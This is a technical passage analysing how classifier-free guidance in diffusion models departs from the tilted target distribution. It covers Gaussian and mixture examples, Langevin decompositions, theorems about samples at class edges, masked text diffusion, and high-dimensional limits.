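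The mean is correct only because we conditioned on $c=0$, the centre of the data. If we condition on $c=m$ instead, the conditional distribution is $N(m,1)$ and the variances stay as in the table, but the means differ. At $\gamma=3$, the tilted distribution has mean $1.5m$, the stochastic sampler's output has mean $1.75m$, and the deterministic sampler's output has mean $2m$. Both samplers therefore overshoot in the direction of the condition, as well as narrowing the output too much.

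### Two separated classes

Bradley and Nakkiran's second counterexample shows that guidance does not always produce a rescaled version of the target that a different value of $\gamma$ would correct. The data consist of two equally common classes, $N(-\mu,1)$ and $N(\mu,1)$, and the sampler is conditioned on the left class. If $\mu$ is large, the classes barely overlap, so the target hardly depends on $\gamma$. In their illustration, the target is approximately $N(-3,1)$ for every $\gamma\ge1$.

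Noise makes the classes overlap, however, and guidance responds to the overlap. With the same noising process as before, the gradient of the noised log-likelihood is

$$\nabla_x\log p_t(c|x)=-\frac{2\mu}{1+t}\,\big(1-p_t(c|x)\big).$$

The gradient is negative everywhere, so guidance pushes every sample to the left, away from the other class. For $\mu=3$ and almost no noise, the push on a sample at $-3$ is negligible. At $t=9$, the same sample has a 14% chance of belonging to the class on the right, and the gradient is $-0.09$. The push on a sample at 0 is about 3.5 times as strong. Guidance shifts the population and can distort its shape, because it pushes harder on the side nearer the other class.

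No closed-form solution is available for this example, so Bradley and Nakkiran ran both samplers with exact scores. The stochastic sampler's output had a shifted mean. The deterministic sampler's output was shifted and visibly lopsided, so it was not Gaussian. The target is Gaussian, and no choice of $\gamma>1$ can correct this mismatch in shape. Chidambaram and colleagues have proved theorems about mixtures of this kind.

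Differences this large are puzzling, because people who generate images with the two samplers tend to find the results similar. To look for an explanation, Bradley and Nakkiran tried three classes centred at $-3$, 0 and 3 with $\gamma=3$. Widening the classes, so that they overlapped more, brought the two outputs closer together. For the middle class, which has a neighbour on each side, even the deterministic output was symmetric. They suggest that many overlapping classes may hide the difference in practice, but leave open which conditions would guarantee this.

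### Langevin steps inside the stochastic sampler

Without guidance, the stochastic sampler equals the deterministic sampler plus Langevin steps for the current density of the samples. Bradley and Nakkiran's main theorem extends this to guidance. In the limit of small steps, one step of the stochastic guided sampler is the sum of two parts:

- a deterministic step for the plain conditional distribution $p(x|c)$, with no guidance;
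- a Langevin step for the noised-then-tilted density with power $2\gamma-1$ in place of $\gamma$.

The proof is a short addition. Write $s_c$ and $s_u$ for the conditional and unconditional scores at time $t$, and return to the variance-preserving process. The deterministic step is

$$-\tfrac12\beta_t\,(x+s_c)\,dt.$$

The Langevin step has size $\beta_t|dt|$ and follows the guided score of strength $2\gamma-1$. Because $dt$ is negative, it reads

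$$-\tfrac12\beta_t\big((2\gamma-1)\,s_c+(2-2\gamma)\,s_u\big)dt+\sqrt{\beta_t}\,d\bar w.$$

In the sum, $s_c$ has the coefficient $1+(2\gamma-1)=2\gamma$ inside the factor $-\tfrac12\beta_t$, and $s_u$ has $2-2\gamma$. The total is

$$-\tfrac12\beta_t\,x\,dt-\beta_t\big(\gamma s_c+(1-\gamma)s_u\big)dt+\sqrt{\beta_t}\,d\bar w,$$

which is exactly the stochastic guided sampler. Nothing in this argument depends on the data being Gaussian. Song and colleagues had already combined the two kinds of step in unguided sampling, under the name "predictor-corrector": the predictor moves samples to the next noise level, and the corrector adjusts them at that level. In their version both parts aim at the same sequence of densities. In guidance the corrector aims at a sharper one.

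The samplers disagree in the Gaussian example because only the stochastic one adds fresh noise. The deterministic guided sampler takes the plain conditional step and adds a push proportional to $\gamma-1$ times the score difference. Each push moves the samples slightly closer to 0, and these contractions multiply over the run, so the variance falls exponentially with $\gamma$. In the stochastic sampler, the noise keeps spreading the samples out again, so the variance settles near the level at which the noise balances the push.

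At the end of the run, that level is the variance of the density with power $2\gamma-1$, which is $2/\big((2\gamma-1)+1\big)=1/\gamma$. This is 0.333 at $\gamma=3$ and 0.133 at $\gamma=7.5$, slightly below the stochastic sampler's 0.388 and 0.143. For large $\gamma$, the stochastic sampler almost reaches the density that its Langevin steps push it toward. That density has nearly twice the intended power, so the sampler's variance is about half the target's.

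The theorem does not guarantee that guidance reaches its target. The sampler takes only one small Langevin step at each noise level, which is generally not enough to converge. Even if the steps converged, the output would be the tilted distribution with power $2\gamma-1$, which is the target only when $\gamma=1$.

The split isn't unique either. The same stochastic equation is also a deterministic guided step of strength $\gamma$ plus a Langevin step for power $\gamma$, and any two strengths that add up to $2\gamma$ would do. This second split shows that the two guided samplers differ by a Langevin step for the noised-then-tilted density. That step leaves the samples' distribution unchanged only if they already have that density, so the samplers agree only in that case. Bradley and Nakkiran make the same point in a footnote. In the Gaussian example at $\gamma=3$, the deterministic part on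 its own would end at a variance of 0.25, the Langevin steps move the variance towards 0.5, and the sampler finishes at 0.388. Both splits are correct but suggest different final distributions, so finding where the samples end up requires a separate calculation.

Bradley and Nakkiran also tried the decomposition on Stable Diffusion XL. They compared ordinary stochastic guidance in 200 steps with 100 plain deterministic steps, each followed by one Langevin step with power $2\gamma-1$. Guidance looked about equally strong in both sets of images. Taking more Langevin steps per noise level made the guidance look stronger, as expected if one step falls well short of convergence. It also tended to improve image quality, sometimes even at $\gamma=1$. With exact scores and infinitely small steps, extra Langevin steps at $\gamma=1$ would change nothing, so the improvement there must come from correcting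 errors caused by the network or the finite step size. They made all these comparisons by eye, to "sanity-check" the theory.

### Guidance in many dimensions

A one-dimensional example can show that guidance narrows a distribution, but an image can vary in thousands of directions, and guidance does not affect them all equally. Li, Wang and Qu (2025) extended the Gaussian analysis to this case in *Towards Understanding the Mechanisms of Classifier-Free Guidance*. They start from the best denoiser that is a linear function of the noisy image. This denoiser depends on the data only through the mean and the covariance matrix, which gives the variance in every direction, so using it amounts to treating the data as Gaussian.

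Let the class have mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$, and let the whole dataset have mean $\mu_u$ and covariance $\Sigma_u$. With noise of variance $t$, the difference of the conditional and unconditional scores is

$$D_t(x)=\Big[(\Sigma_u+tI)^{-1}-(\Sigma_c+tI)^{-1}\Big](x-\mu_c)+(\Sigma_u+tI)^{-1}(\mu_c-\mu_u).$$

Guidance adds $\gamma-1$ times this difference to the conditional score. Li and colleagues divide the difference into three components. (Their $\gamma$ is $\gamma-1$ here.)

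The last term is a mean shift. It does not depend on $x$, so it pushes every sample in the same direction, roughly from the average image of the dataset towards the average image of the class. The other two components come from the positive and negative eigenvalues of the matrix in square brackets. Positive eigenvalues belong to directions in which the clean image, given the noisy one, is more uncertain within the class than within the dataset as a whole. Guidance increases a sample's deviation from the class mean along these directions, which amplifies features specific to the class. Along the directions with negative eigenvalues, where the dataset varies more than the class, guidance reduces the deviation and suppresses generic features such as background clutter.

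To solve the deterministic sampler, Li and colleagues assume that the two covariance matrices have the same eigenvectors. Take one such direction, with variance $\lambda_c$ in the class and $\lambda_u$ in the dataset. Starting from very high noise and ending at none, their solution gives an output variance of

$$\lambda_c\left(\frac{\lambda_c}{\lambda_u}\right)^{\gamma-1}.$$

With $\lambda_c=1$ and $\lambda_u=2$ this is $2^{1-\gamma}$, Bradley and Nakkiran's result. In the linear model, the errors come from differences in covariance. If the two variances are equal in every direction, only the mean shift remains and guidance is exact, as in the earlier example of two Gaussians with variance 1.

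Guidance reduces variety in the one-dimensional example, but the formula shows that it can also increase it. The output varies more than the class in directions where the class varies more than the dataset. Li and colleagues tested their solution on a two-dimensional example in which the class has variances of 10 and 3 along the two axes and the dataset has variances of 3 and 10. At $\gamma=2$, the formula gives output variances of 33.3 and 0.9.

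Along the second axis, the tilted distribution has variance 1.76, so guidance again narrows too much. Along the first axis, no tilted distribution exists, because $p(x|c)^2/p(x)$ grows without limit as $x$ moves away from the centre, so it cannot be normalised. This happens, again, because the two Gaussians cannot be a class and the population containing it. The linear model therefore describes how guidance acts along class-specific directions, but beyond a certain strength there is no tilted distribution to measure the error against.

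### How far the linear picture holds in trained networks

Li and colleagues tested the decomposition mainly on EDM, a diffusion model that generates 64-by-64-pixel images in the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its sampler starts from noise with standard deviation 80 and removes nearly all of it. From 80 down to about 4, the trained denoiser behaves much like the linear one. In this range, Li and colleagues kept the network's conditional score but replaced the real guidance term with its linear counterpart. The finished images closely resembled those from real guidance, and both kinds of guidance changed the overall layout.

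They could then switch on one component at a time. In most of the ten classes they studied, the mean shift alone reproduced most of the effect of guidance. For coffee mugs, however, amplifying class-specific directions mattered more. The mean shift improved their quality score only up to a moderate strength, beyond which the loss of variety made the score worse. The other two components helped over a wider range of strengths. Because the mean shift is the same for every sample, one can apply it once, to the starting noise, and then sample without guidance. With a shift of suitable size, this improved the scores in all five classes for which they report it.

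The linear model in these tests partly describes the network, because its means and covariances come from 50,000 images per class that the trained network generated. Li and colleagues used generated images because ImageNet has only about a thousand photographs per class, too few to estimate the covariance well. They report that their main conclusions also hold with statistics from the real photographs. They chose the range of noise levels for each class by hand, so the agreement is somewhat less impressive than it would be with a fixed range.

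At lower noise, the effects of linear guidance differ visibly from those of real guidance, which sharpens details without changing the layout. The mean shift also becomes harmful. Li and colleagues therefore tried letting the directions depend on the image. They computed how the conditional and unconditional denoisers respond to small changes in the current noisy image, subtracted the unconditional response from the conditional one, and amplified the directions in which the conditional response is stronger. This sharpened details much as real guidance does. Amplifying all the leading directions of the conditional denoiser, without this subtraction, often produced oversaturated colours instead. Li and colleagues call their method a heuristic and say that it does not always match real guidance. They found similar patterns in EDM-2, which generates larger images in a compressed representation,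 though their quality scores there cover only one class, golden retrievers.

They attribute the usefulness of guidance to network error. If a network had learned the class distribution perfectly, they argue, sampling at $\gamma=1$ would already give good images and guidance would only distort them. As evidence that it has not, they measured the average FID between pairs of the ten classes, where a higher value means more distinct classes. Real photographs scored 226.6. Unguided samples scored 214.6 with 20 steps and 216.3 with 100 steps of a more accurate method, so finite steps explain only a small part of the shortfall. Guidance at $\gamma=5$ raised the score to 258.9, well above the value for real photographs. An exact tilt at that strength would presumably also push the classes further apart than they are in the data, so we cannot tell from this score how much of the separation comes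 from the tilt and how much from the sampler's failure to produce it.

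## What is proved for data made of several classes: samples at the far edge and lower diversity

Chidambaram and colleagues begin with two classes that occupy separate regions. The likelihood is then always 0 or 1, so the tilted distribution is the distribution of the requested class for every $\gamma>0$, and a correct sampler would produce the same distribution of samples at every such strength.

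As $\gamma$ grows, guided samples instead crowd towards the side of the class farthest from the other class. Chidambaram and colleagues describe this as sampling from the "boundary" of the class, meaning its outer edge, not the border between the two classes. Guidance moves samples away from that border. The preference for outer points comes from the overlap that noise creates between the classes. It can't come from the likelihood, which is 1 throughout the class.

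### The theorem for classes with edges

The theorem concerns one-dimensional data with two equally common classes. The requested class lies on the interval $[\alpha_1,\alpha_2]$ and the other class on the mirror image $[-\alpha_2,-\alpha_1]$. A constant $\beta\ge1$ limits how much the two densities can differ, with $\beta=1$ if both are uniform. Write $w=\gamma-1$ for the extra guidance. If $w$ is large enough, the deterministic sampler with exact scores puts the sample in the strip

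$$\Big(\alpha_2\Big(1-\frac{32}{\sqrt{\ln w}}\Big),\ \alpha_2\Big)$$

with probability at least $1-\exp\!\big(-w\alpha_1^2/(512\beta^2)\big)$. The strip ends at the outer edge and shrinks as $w$ grows, so the samples also lose variety.

For uniform classes on $[1,2]$ and $[-2,-1]$, the theorem gives useful information only when $w$ exceeds roughly $10^{19{,}000}$, and at that strength it places the samples between about 1.7 and 2. Chidambaram and colleagues say that they did not try to find the smallest $w$ for which their guarantees hold. The theorem establishes which way the samples drift and where they end up when $w$ is large enough, but evidence for the strengths people use has to come from experiments.

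### Push, overshoot and return

The proof follows a single sample through three stages. It measures progress by $s=a_t$, the factor that multiplies the clean sample, which rises from nearly 0 to 1 during sampling. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the noisy sample $x$ belongs to the other class, $\bar c$. The deterministic guided sampler then follows

$$\frac{dx}{ds}=\frac{\mathbb E[x_0|x,c]-s\,x}{1-s^2}+\frac{w\,q(x)}{1-s^2}\Big(\mathbb E[x_0|x,c]-\mathbb E[x_0|x,\bar c]\Big).$$

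The fraction on the left is the ordinary conditional sampler, which pulls the sample towards its class. The rest is the guidance term. As in Bradley and Nakkiran's two-class example, it pushes the sample away from the wrong class, and the push grows with the probability that the sample belongs to that class.

At high noise the two classes are hard to tell apart, so $q$ is not small and the factor $w$ makes the push very large. The sample moves outwards at a speed of at least order $\sqrt w$. The push dominates until $q$ falls to about $1/w$, which happens only once the sample reaches a position of order $\ln w$. For large $w$ this is well beyond the class, so the sample overshoots. The proof shows that it reaches at least $\ln(w)/(16\alpha_2)$.

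The push then fades and the conditional sampler pulls the sample back, but the sample cannot re-enter the class before $s$ reaches $1-16\alpha_2^2/\ln w$, close to the end of the run. By then so little noise remains that the sample can move only a distance of order $\alpha_2/\sqrt{\ln w}$ into the interval, and it stops near the edge where it entered.

A shorter argument also shows why the samples end up at the outer edge. In one dimension, deterministic trajectories can't cross, so the unguided conditional sampler keeps samples in order. A sample at the 99th percentile of the noised class ends at the 99th percentile of the clean class. Guidance pushes a sample outwards, which raises its percentile, and once the push stops, the conditional sampler carries the sample to the same percentile of the clean class. Any outward push therefore causes this bias, even without an overshoot.

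### Tests on squares and handwritten digits

For the two-dimensional test, Chidambaram and colleagues used two classes, each uniform over a square with sides of length 1, centred at $-2$ and $+2$ on the horizontal axis. They estimated the scores by averaging over random samples from the known distributions, without a neural network. They then solved the deterministic equation with a high-accuracy solver to draw 500 samples at each guidance strength $\gamma$. As $\gamma$ rose, the samples concentrated on the side of the square facing away from the other class. At large $\gamma$, the average trajectory also overshot and turned back.

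Some runs at high strength ended outside the square because of numerical instability or errors in the estimated scores. The plots of samples and trajectories omit these runs and show the proportion that succeeded. At $\gamma=4$, the samples were sharply concentrated, and far more of them ended inside the square than at higher strengths. This suggested, as a rule of thumb, using the largest strength at which the average trajectory does not turn back.

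They repeated the test on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, with one digit as the requested class and the other nine together as the other class. They projected each trajectory onto the line between the two classes' average images to view it in one dimension. The trajectories again overshot and returned at high strength, and they again thought $\gamma=4$ looked best. The pattern was much the same whichever digit they requested.

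The MNIST test gives weaker evidence than the squares that guided samples don't follow the tilted distribution. It used a trained network, whose errors also affect the output, and nobody knows the exact tilted distribution of handwritten digits. It also used the stochastic sampler with 400 steps, whereas the theorem covers only the deterministic one. The test does show that overshoot also occurs with data other than intervals and squares. Overshoot matters for trained networks because it moves samples into regions with little training data, and Chidambaram and colleagues have a separate theorem about the resulting errors.

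### Gaussian classes, which have no edge

If the classes have no outer edge, nothing stops the drift. Chidambaram and colleagues proved this for the mixture $\tfrac12N(1,1)+\tfrac12N(-1,1)$ with the class centred at 1 as the condition. The deterministic guided sampler reduces to

$$\frac{dx}{ds}=(w+1)-w\tanh(s\,x),\qquad s\ \text{from 0 to 1},$$

where the starting value $x(0)$ is a standard Gaussian. At $w=0$ every sample simply moves one unit to the right, which is correct.

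According to their summary of the theorem, nearly all samples pass $\sqrt w$ for large $w$. The formal version is weaker. It states that a sample passes $\sqrt{w+1}/4$ with probability at least $1-e^{-\Omega(w)}$, so the failure probability shrinks exponentially in $w$. The theorem doesn't specify the rate or how large $w$ must be.

To prove the weaker bound, suppose a sample starts at or above $-\sqrt{w+1}/2$. While it is negative, its speed is at least $w+1$, so it reaches 0 by $s=1/(2\sqrt{w+1})$. For the same length of time afterwards, $s\,x$ stays below $\tfrac12$, so $\tanh(s\,x)$ does too, and the speed exceeds $(w+1)/2$. This carries the sample past $\sqrt{w+1}/4$, and it never moves back because the speed is always positive. The argument works for every $w\ge0$ and gives the missing constants, because the failure probability is at most the chance that a standard Gaussian falls below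 $-\sqrt{w+1}/2$.

The tilted distribution also moves outwards in this example, because samples farther from the other class have a higher likelihood. Its density is proportional to

$$e^{-(x-1)^2/2}\,\big(1+e^{-2x}\big)^{-w}.$$

Setting the derivative of the target's log-density to zero gives $(x-1)(e^{2x}+1)=2w$ at the mode. Because of the exponential, the mode grows only like $\tfrac12\ln w$. At $w=100$, the mode and the formal bound are both about 2.5. The bound still separates the two distributions, because virtually all guided samples lie above it but only about 55% of the target's mass does.

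Solving the sampler's equation numerically gives a much larger gap than the bound does. Trajectories keep their order, so the one that starts at 0 ends at the median of the output.

| γ | Median of the tilted distribution | Median of deterministic guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 11 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| 101 | 2.6 | 10.2 |

At $\gamma=101$ the guided median is close to $\sqrt w$, so the informal version of the theorem describes typical samples well. Under the tilted distribution, values above 5 have a probability of less than 0.1%. The mismatch also occurs at lower strengths. At $\gamma=4$ guidance moves the median by 1.3, while tilting would move it by 0.5.

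These theorems concern the deterministic sampler, but for the two Gaussian classes the stochastic sampler's output also lies farther from the other class than the target does. The penalty in its output density grows with the disagreement between the conditional and unconditional scores, which here shrinks steadily with distance from the other class. If we add the same noise to two clean samples, the one farther from the other class stays farther away at every noise level, so its penalty is smaller. The resulting outward shift agrees with the shifted mean in Bradley and Nakkiran's simulations.

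### Rising confidence and falling diversity

Other theorems describe guided samples by summary measures such as the classifier's confidence. *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves results of this kind for Gaussian mixtures. According to a summary by Chidambaram and colleagues, guidance never lowers the probability of the requested class, and that probability tends to 1 as the guidance strength grows. Guidance also never raises the entropy of the output, a measure of how spread out the samples are. Wu and colleagues bounded the gain in confidence but not the loss of entropy.

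*Provable Efficiency of Guidance in Diffusion Models for General Data Distribution* (Li and Jiao, 2025) proves a result for the stochastic sampler without assuming that the data is a mixture. The result concerns the average of $1/p(c|x)$, the reciprocal of the classifier's probability. The proof starts from an identity for ordinary conditional sampling. Given a noisy sample $x_t$ and the condition $c$, the less noisy sample $x_s$ has density $p(x_s|x_t)\,p_s(c|x_s)/p_t(c|x_t)$. Multiplying this density by $1/p_s(c|x_s)$ cancels the likelihood in the numerator, and integrating over $x_s$ leaves $1/p_t(c|x_t)$. So without guidance, the reciprocal stays constant on average during sampling.

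Guidance adds a push along $D_t$, the difference of the conditional and unconditional scores, and the reciprocal falls in that direction because its gradient is $-D_t/p_t(c|x_t)$. Its average therefore decreases at the rate

$$(\gamma-1)\,\beta_t\,\frac{\|D_t(x_t)\|^2}{p_t(c|x_t)}.$$

Stronger guidance does not necessarily improve every sample. Li and Jiao compared guided samples with unguided counterparts for a class $\tfrac12N(1,1)+\tfrac12N(-1,1)$ that surrounds a competing class $N(0,1)$, using 10,000 trials at each guidance strength $w$. At every strength tested below $w=10$, some guided samples had a lower class probability than their counterparts, although the average reciprocal of that probability kept improving. They found the same pattern in 20,000 ImageNet samples from a pretrained model. This limits how far the result of Wu and colleagues extends, which Li and Jiao say holds only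 under specific conditions.

The reciprocal gives most weight to very bad samples, so a few that the classifier gives almost no chance of belonging to the class can dominate its average. If every sample has some chance of belonging to the class, that average at $\gamma=1$ is $1/p(c)$, which is 1000 for a class that makes up a thousandth of the data. Li and Jiao chose the measure mainly because it makes the proof work, though they also argue that it suits guidance, whose purpose is to avoid misclassified samples.

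The tilted distribution has the same trends, so they do not show that guidance misses its target. As $\gamma$ grows, its average of $\log p(c|x)$ never falls and its average reciprocal never rises. In the earlier example of three pictures that may show a corgi, raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 3 in an exact sampler would lower the average reciprocal from 2 to 1.25 and halve the entropy. Detecting a mismatch requires comparing guided samples with the target itself. The example of two separate classes is useful here because its target does not change with $\gamma$, so any change in the samples must be an error.

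### A closed form for a class with several modes

Pfrommer and colleagues obtained their closed form for a convenient pair of distributions. The conditional distribution is a mixture of Gaussians that share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and whose means $\mu_k$ all lie at the same Mahalanobis distance (distance scaled by $\Sigma$) from a centre $\bar\mu$. The unconditional distribution is a single Gaussian with mean $\bar\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and the starting noise also has covariance $\Sigma$.

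With these choices, the velocity of the deterministic guided sampler is

$$\dot a_t\Big[\bar\mu+\gamma\sum_k \pi_k(x_t)\,(\mu_k-\bar\mu)\Big],$$

where $\dot a_t$ is the rate of change of $a_t$ and $\pi_k(x_t)$ is the probability that the noisy sample belongs to component $k$. This is also the velocity of an ordinary, unguided sampler for a stretched mixture, with means $\bar\mu+\gamma(\mu_k-\bar\mu)$ and covariance $\gamma\Sigma$. The probabilities $\pi_k$ are the same in both cases because the larger offsets and the larger covariance cancel.

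If the sampler began with noise of covariance $\gamma\Sigma$, it would therefore produce the stretched mixture exactly. It begins with covariance $\Sigma$, so large starting values are rarer than the stretched mixture requires. The actual output is the stretched mixture multiplied by a factor proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\gamma-1}{2\gamma}\,\|z(x)\|^2\Big),$$

where $z(x)$ is the starting noise that leads to $x$ and its length is again in units of $\Sigma$. Guidance thus magnifies by $\gamma$ whatever distinguishes each component from the centre. It then concentrates the samples around the output that the sampler produces from zero noise.

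Pfrommer and colleagues proved that the factor never falls off faster around that central output than a Gaussian with covariance $\frac{\gamma}{\gamma-1}\Sigma$. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, this covariance approaches $\Sigma$, the covariance of a single component, so the factor cannot by itself concentrate the whole distribution at one point.

With a single component, the formula gives a Gaussian with its mean multiplied by $\gamma$ and its covariance still $\Sigma$, which agrees with the earlier case where guidance was exact. With two components in one dimension, Pfrommer and colleagues eliminate $z(x)$ and write the density explicitly. In one of their examples, the class is $\tfrac12N(-3,1)+\tfrac12N(3,1)$ and the unconditional distribution is $N(0,1)$. At $\gamma=3$ the stretched mixture has modes at $-9$ and $9$ with variance 3. Zero noise leads to 0, midway between the modes, where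 there are almost no samples to concentrate, so the factor multiplying the stretched mixture only makes each mode lean towards 0.

Guidance is meant to sample the density $p(x|c)^3p(x)^{-2}$, which in the same example has modes very near $-9$ and $9$, each with variance 1. The middle half of this density's positive samples lies between 8.3 and 9.7, compared with 7.2 to 9.0 for the guided output. Guidance moves samples far from the class's own modes at $-3$ and $3$, but not as far out as those of the target density.

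This is the reverse of the error for two competing classes, where guided samples went too far out. The path penalty explains both errors. For competing classes, the conditional and unconditional scores agree most closely far from the other class, so the penalty moves samples outwards relative to the target. In Pfrommer and colleagues' model, the scores agree most closely at the centre, so the penalty moves samples inwards. Whether guidance overshoots or undershoots the tilted distribution therefore depends on the data and on the unconditional model.

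Pfrommer and colleagues chose the single Gaussian because they consider a practical unconditional model simpler than the conditional one, whereas theories based on exact scores make it more complex. Their choice also resembles methods that guide a model with a weaker version of itself. But their "unconditional" distribution is therefore not the population that contains the class. In the example, it has variance 1 and the class has variance 10, so it is narrower than the class. The formula depends on the requirement of equal covariances, which Pfrommer and colleagues call unrealistic.

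The formula from Pfrommer and colleagues thus combines two of the three sources of error: a strength other than 1 and a specific, deliberate error in the unconditional model. It may describe real generators better than a theory with perfect networks does, and they report matching patterns in images. They note that their model may stop applying if unconditional models improve. The results on competing classes are more relevant to what guidance does with perfect networks.

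### Guidance on words instead of pixels

Diffusion models can also generate text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Gaussian noise can't be meaningfully added to a word, so masked diffusion replaces random tokens with a mask symbol until only masks remain. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) explains the reverse process, which starts from masks alone. A network predicts the missing tokens, the sampler keeps a few of the predictions, and the cycle repeats. Most open-source diffusion language models build on this method.

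Because tokens are discrete, the sampler has no gradient to adjust. A common form of classifier-free guidance for masked diffusion instead changes the rate at which a masked position turns into a given token. The new rate is the conditional rate raised to the power $\gamma$ times the unconditional rate raised to the power $1-\gamma$. Kuleshov and colleagues present classifier-free guidance as a way to sample the tilted distribution. In *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models*, He, Rojas and Tao (2025) solved the rate-based version for exact networks and found that it samples the tilted distribution for one token but generally not for two.

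A single token is either fully masked or fully visible, with no noise levels in between. The noised-then-tilted and tilted-then-noised densities always agree at full noise and at no noise, so they always agree for a single token. If two classes have no token in common, guidance correctly leaves the requested class unchanged at every strength.

With two tokens there is an intermediate state, in which one token is visible and the other masked. Suppose the sampler reveals $x_1$ first. It then knows only the average likelihood of the captions that begin with $x_1$, and it raises that average to the power $\gamma$. The correct rule would average the powers. Write

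$$c(x_1)=\frac{\mathbb E[L^\gamma|x_1]}{(\mathbb E[L|x_1])^\gamma}$$

for the same Jensen ratio that appeared with Gaussian noise, and $d(x_2)$ for the corresponding ratio when the sampler reveals the other token first. He and colleagues' formula for the output is then

$$p_{\text{guided}}(x_1,x_2)\;\propto\;p_\gamma(x_1,x_2|c)\left(\frac1{c(x_1)}+\frac1{d(x_2)}\right).$$

For example, suppose a class of animals has three equally common captions, "grey cat", "brown dog" and "white horse", and an equally large class of objects has "brown chair", "white chair" and "toy horse". No caption belongs to both classes, so the tilted distribution gives each animal a third of the samples at every strength. But "brown", "white" and "horse" each occur in both classes, and given only one of these words, the probability of an animal is 50%. The formula gives the following shares for $w=0$, 1, 5 and 15.

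| Caption | Words that also describe objects | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 6 | γ = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey cat | none | 33.3% | 44.4% | 64.6% | 66.7% |
| brown dog | one | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| white horse | both | 33.3% | 22.2% | 2.0% | 0.002% |

Guidance favours the caption that has least in common with the other class, even though all three captions are certain to describe animals. This resembles the drift of the continuous samples, although captions have no outer edge.

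Guidance also changes how quickly the masks disappear. For a single token, it multiplies the total rate of unmasking by

$$Z=\sum_x p(x|c)^\gamma\,p(x)^{1-\gamma},$$

which is at least 1 for $\gamma\ge1$ and usually grows exponentially with $\gamma$. If the class makes up half the data and shares no token with the rest, $Z=2^w$, or 32 at $w=5$. At the moment when an unguided sampler still has a 90% chance of showing the mask, the guided sampler has a chance of only $0.9^{32}$, about 3%.

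With exact rates and infinitely small steps, the faster pace does not affect the output for a single token. In practice, steps are finite, and an abrupt change within one step can cause errors. He and colleagues trained small networks on one- and two-token data and sampled them in 50 steps. In the one-token case, the distance between the samples and the final distribution followed the theory at small $w$ but stopped falling at large $w$. They suspect the sudden unmasking is responsible.

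*Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion* (2025, published at ICLR 2026) analyzes low-dimensional masked diffusion and finds that strong guidance harms quality early in sampling, when most tokens are still masked, but that guidance near the end can improve it. The paper attributes part of the harm to existing implementations, which can unmask tokens too quickly at the start. Its fix smooths the transition from the masked state to the data and requires changing one line of code. Experiments on conditional image and text generation supported the change, although the theory does not extend to data of that size.

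Unmasking at the ordinary speed would not by itself restore the tilted distribution. In the caption example, dividing the rates at each position by their sum would make both positions unmask at that speed. At $\gamma=2$ this would raise the share of "white horse" from 22.2% to 22.5%, far below a third, because the sampler would still choose its first word by the average likelihood raised to a power.

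## Whether the mismatch disappears in high dimension

Most of the exact results above concern one or two dimensions, whereas an image has thousands. Two groups have analyzed guidance with exact scores as the dimension $d$ grows, and they disagree. *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues, 2025) and its final version, *Overshoot and Shrinkage in Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), find that the errors vanish. *Emergence of Distortions in High-Dimensional Guided Diffusion Models* (Ventura, Achilli and colleagues, 2026) finds that they can persist.

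Both groups compare guided samples with the plain conditional distribution $p(x|c)$, not with the tilted distribution. If the classes hardly overlap, this makes no difference, because the tilt changes almost nothing. If they overlap, the tilt accounts for part of the departure from $p(x|c)$, as in Bradley and Nakkiran's Gaussian example.

### Two classes that move apart as the dimension grows

In their main model, Pavasovic and colleagues use two equally common Gaussian classes with means $\pm m$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. They hold $|m|^2/d$ fixed, usually by setting $|m|=\sqrt d$, so the class centres move apart as $d$ grows while the classes keep their width. At $d=200$ and $\sigma=1$, the centres are 28 standard deviations apart, so the tilted and conditional distributions are practically identical.

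Their noising process has $\beta_t=2$, which gives $a_t=e^{-t}$. Write $\Gamma_t=1+(\sigma^2-1)e^{-2t}$ for the variance of a noised class. For the class at $+m$, the difference of the conditional and unconditional scores is

$$D_t(x)=\frac{e^{-t}m}{\Gamma_t}\Big(1-\tanh\frac{e^{-t}\,x\cdot m}{\Gamma_t}\Big).$$

It always points along $m$, so guidance leaves the distribution correct in every direction perpendicular to $m$. The remaining problem is one-dimensional and involves only $q=x\cdot m/|m|$, the position along the line through the two centres.

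At high noise, the noised centres are $\sqrt d\,e^{-t}$ from the origin, which is less than the standard deviation of the noise, so an unguided, unconditional sample could still end in either class. At this stage, guidance is as strong as the conditional score and pushes the sample towards the requested class. The distance and the standard deviation become equal at $t_s=\tfrac12\ln d$, which physicists call the speciation time. Well after this time in the run, the argument of the hyperbolic tangent is of order $d$, and the guidance term is exponentially small.

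The early push still displaces the samples, and they have to lose this displacement before the end. The stochastic sampler does this by itself. If guidance has moved the average of $q$ by $\delta$ at time $t_1$ and has no effect afterwards, the displacement at the end of the run is

$$\delta\,\frac{e^{-t_1}\sigma^2}{1+(\sigma^2-1)e^{-2t_1}}.$$

At the speciation time, $e^{-t_1}=1/\sqrt d$, so the remaining error is about $\sigma^2\delta/\sqrt d$. Since $\delta$ is of order 1, this error vanishes as $d$ grows.

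Simulations with $\sigma=1$ support this. The spread of the guided samples along $m$ should be 1. At $d=5$ it was 0.85 with $\gamma=2.5$ and 0.83 with $\gamma=21$, while at $d=200$ it was 1.00 at both strengths. In another simulation, with $d=16$, $\sigma=2$ and $\gamma=9$, most of the overshoot in the mean arose before the class was decided. Constant guidance gave a mean of 5.56 instead of the correct 4. Switching guidance off at the speciation time lowered the mean only to 5.29, but switching it off much earlier, at $t=3.19$, lowered it to 4.12.

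The error disappears because the classes move far apart, although Pavasovic and colleagues call their result a "blessing of dimensionality". The equation for $q$ depends on $d$ only through $|m|$, so two one-dimensional classes with centres 28 standard deviations apart would give the same result, and adding a thousand directions in which the classes do not differ would change nothing. The result is also consistent with Chidambaram and colleagues' theorem about samples at the outer edge, because that theorem concerns increasing $\gamma$ with the classes fixed, whereas here the classes move apart at fixed $\gamma$.

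### The deterministic sampler keeps the displacement

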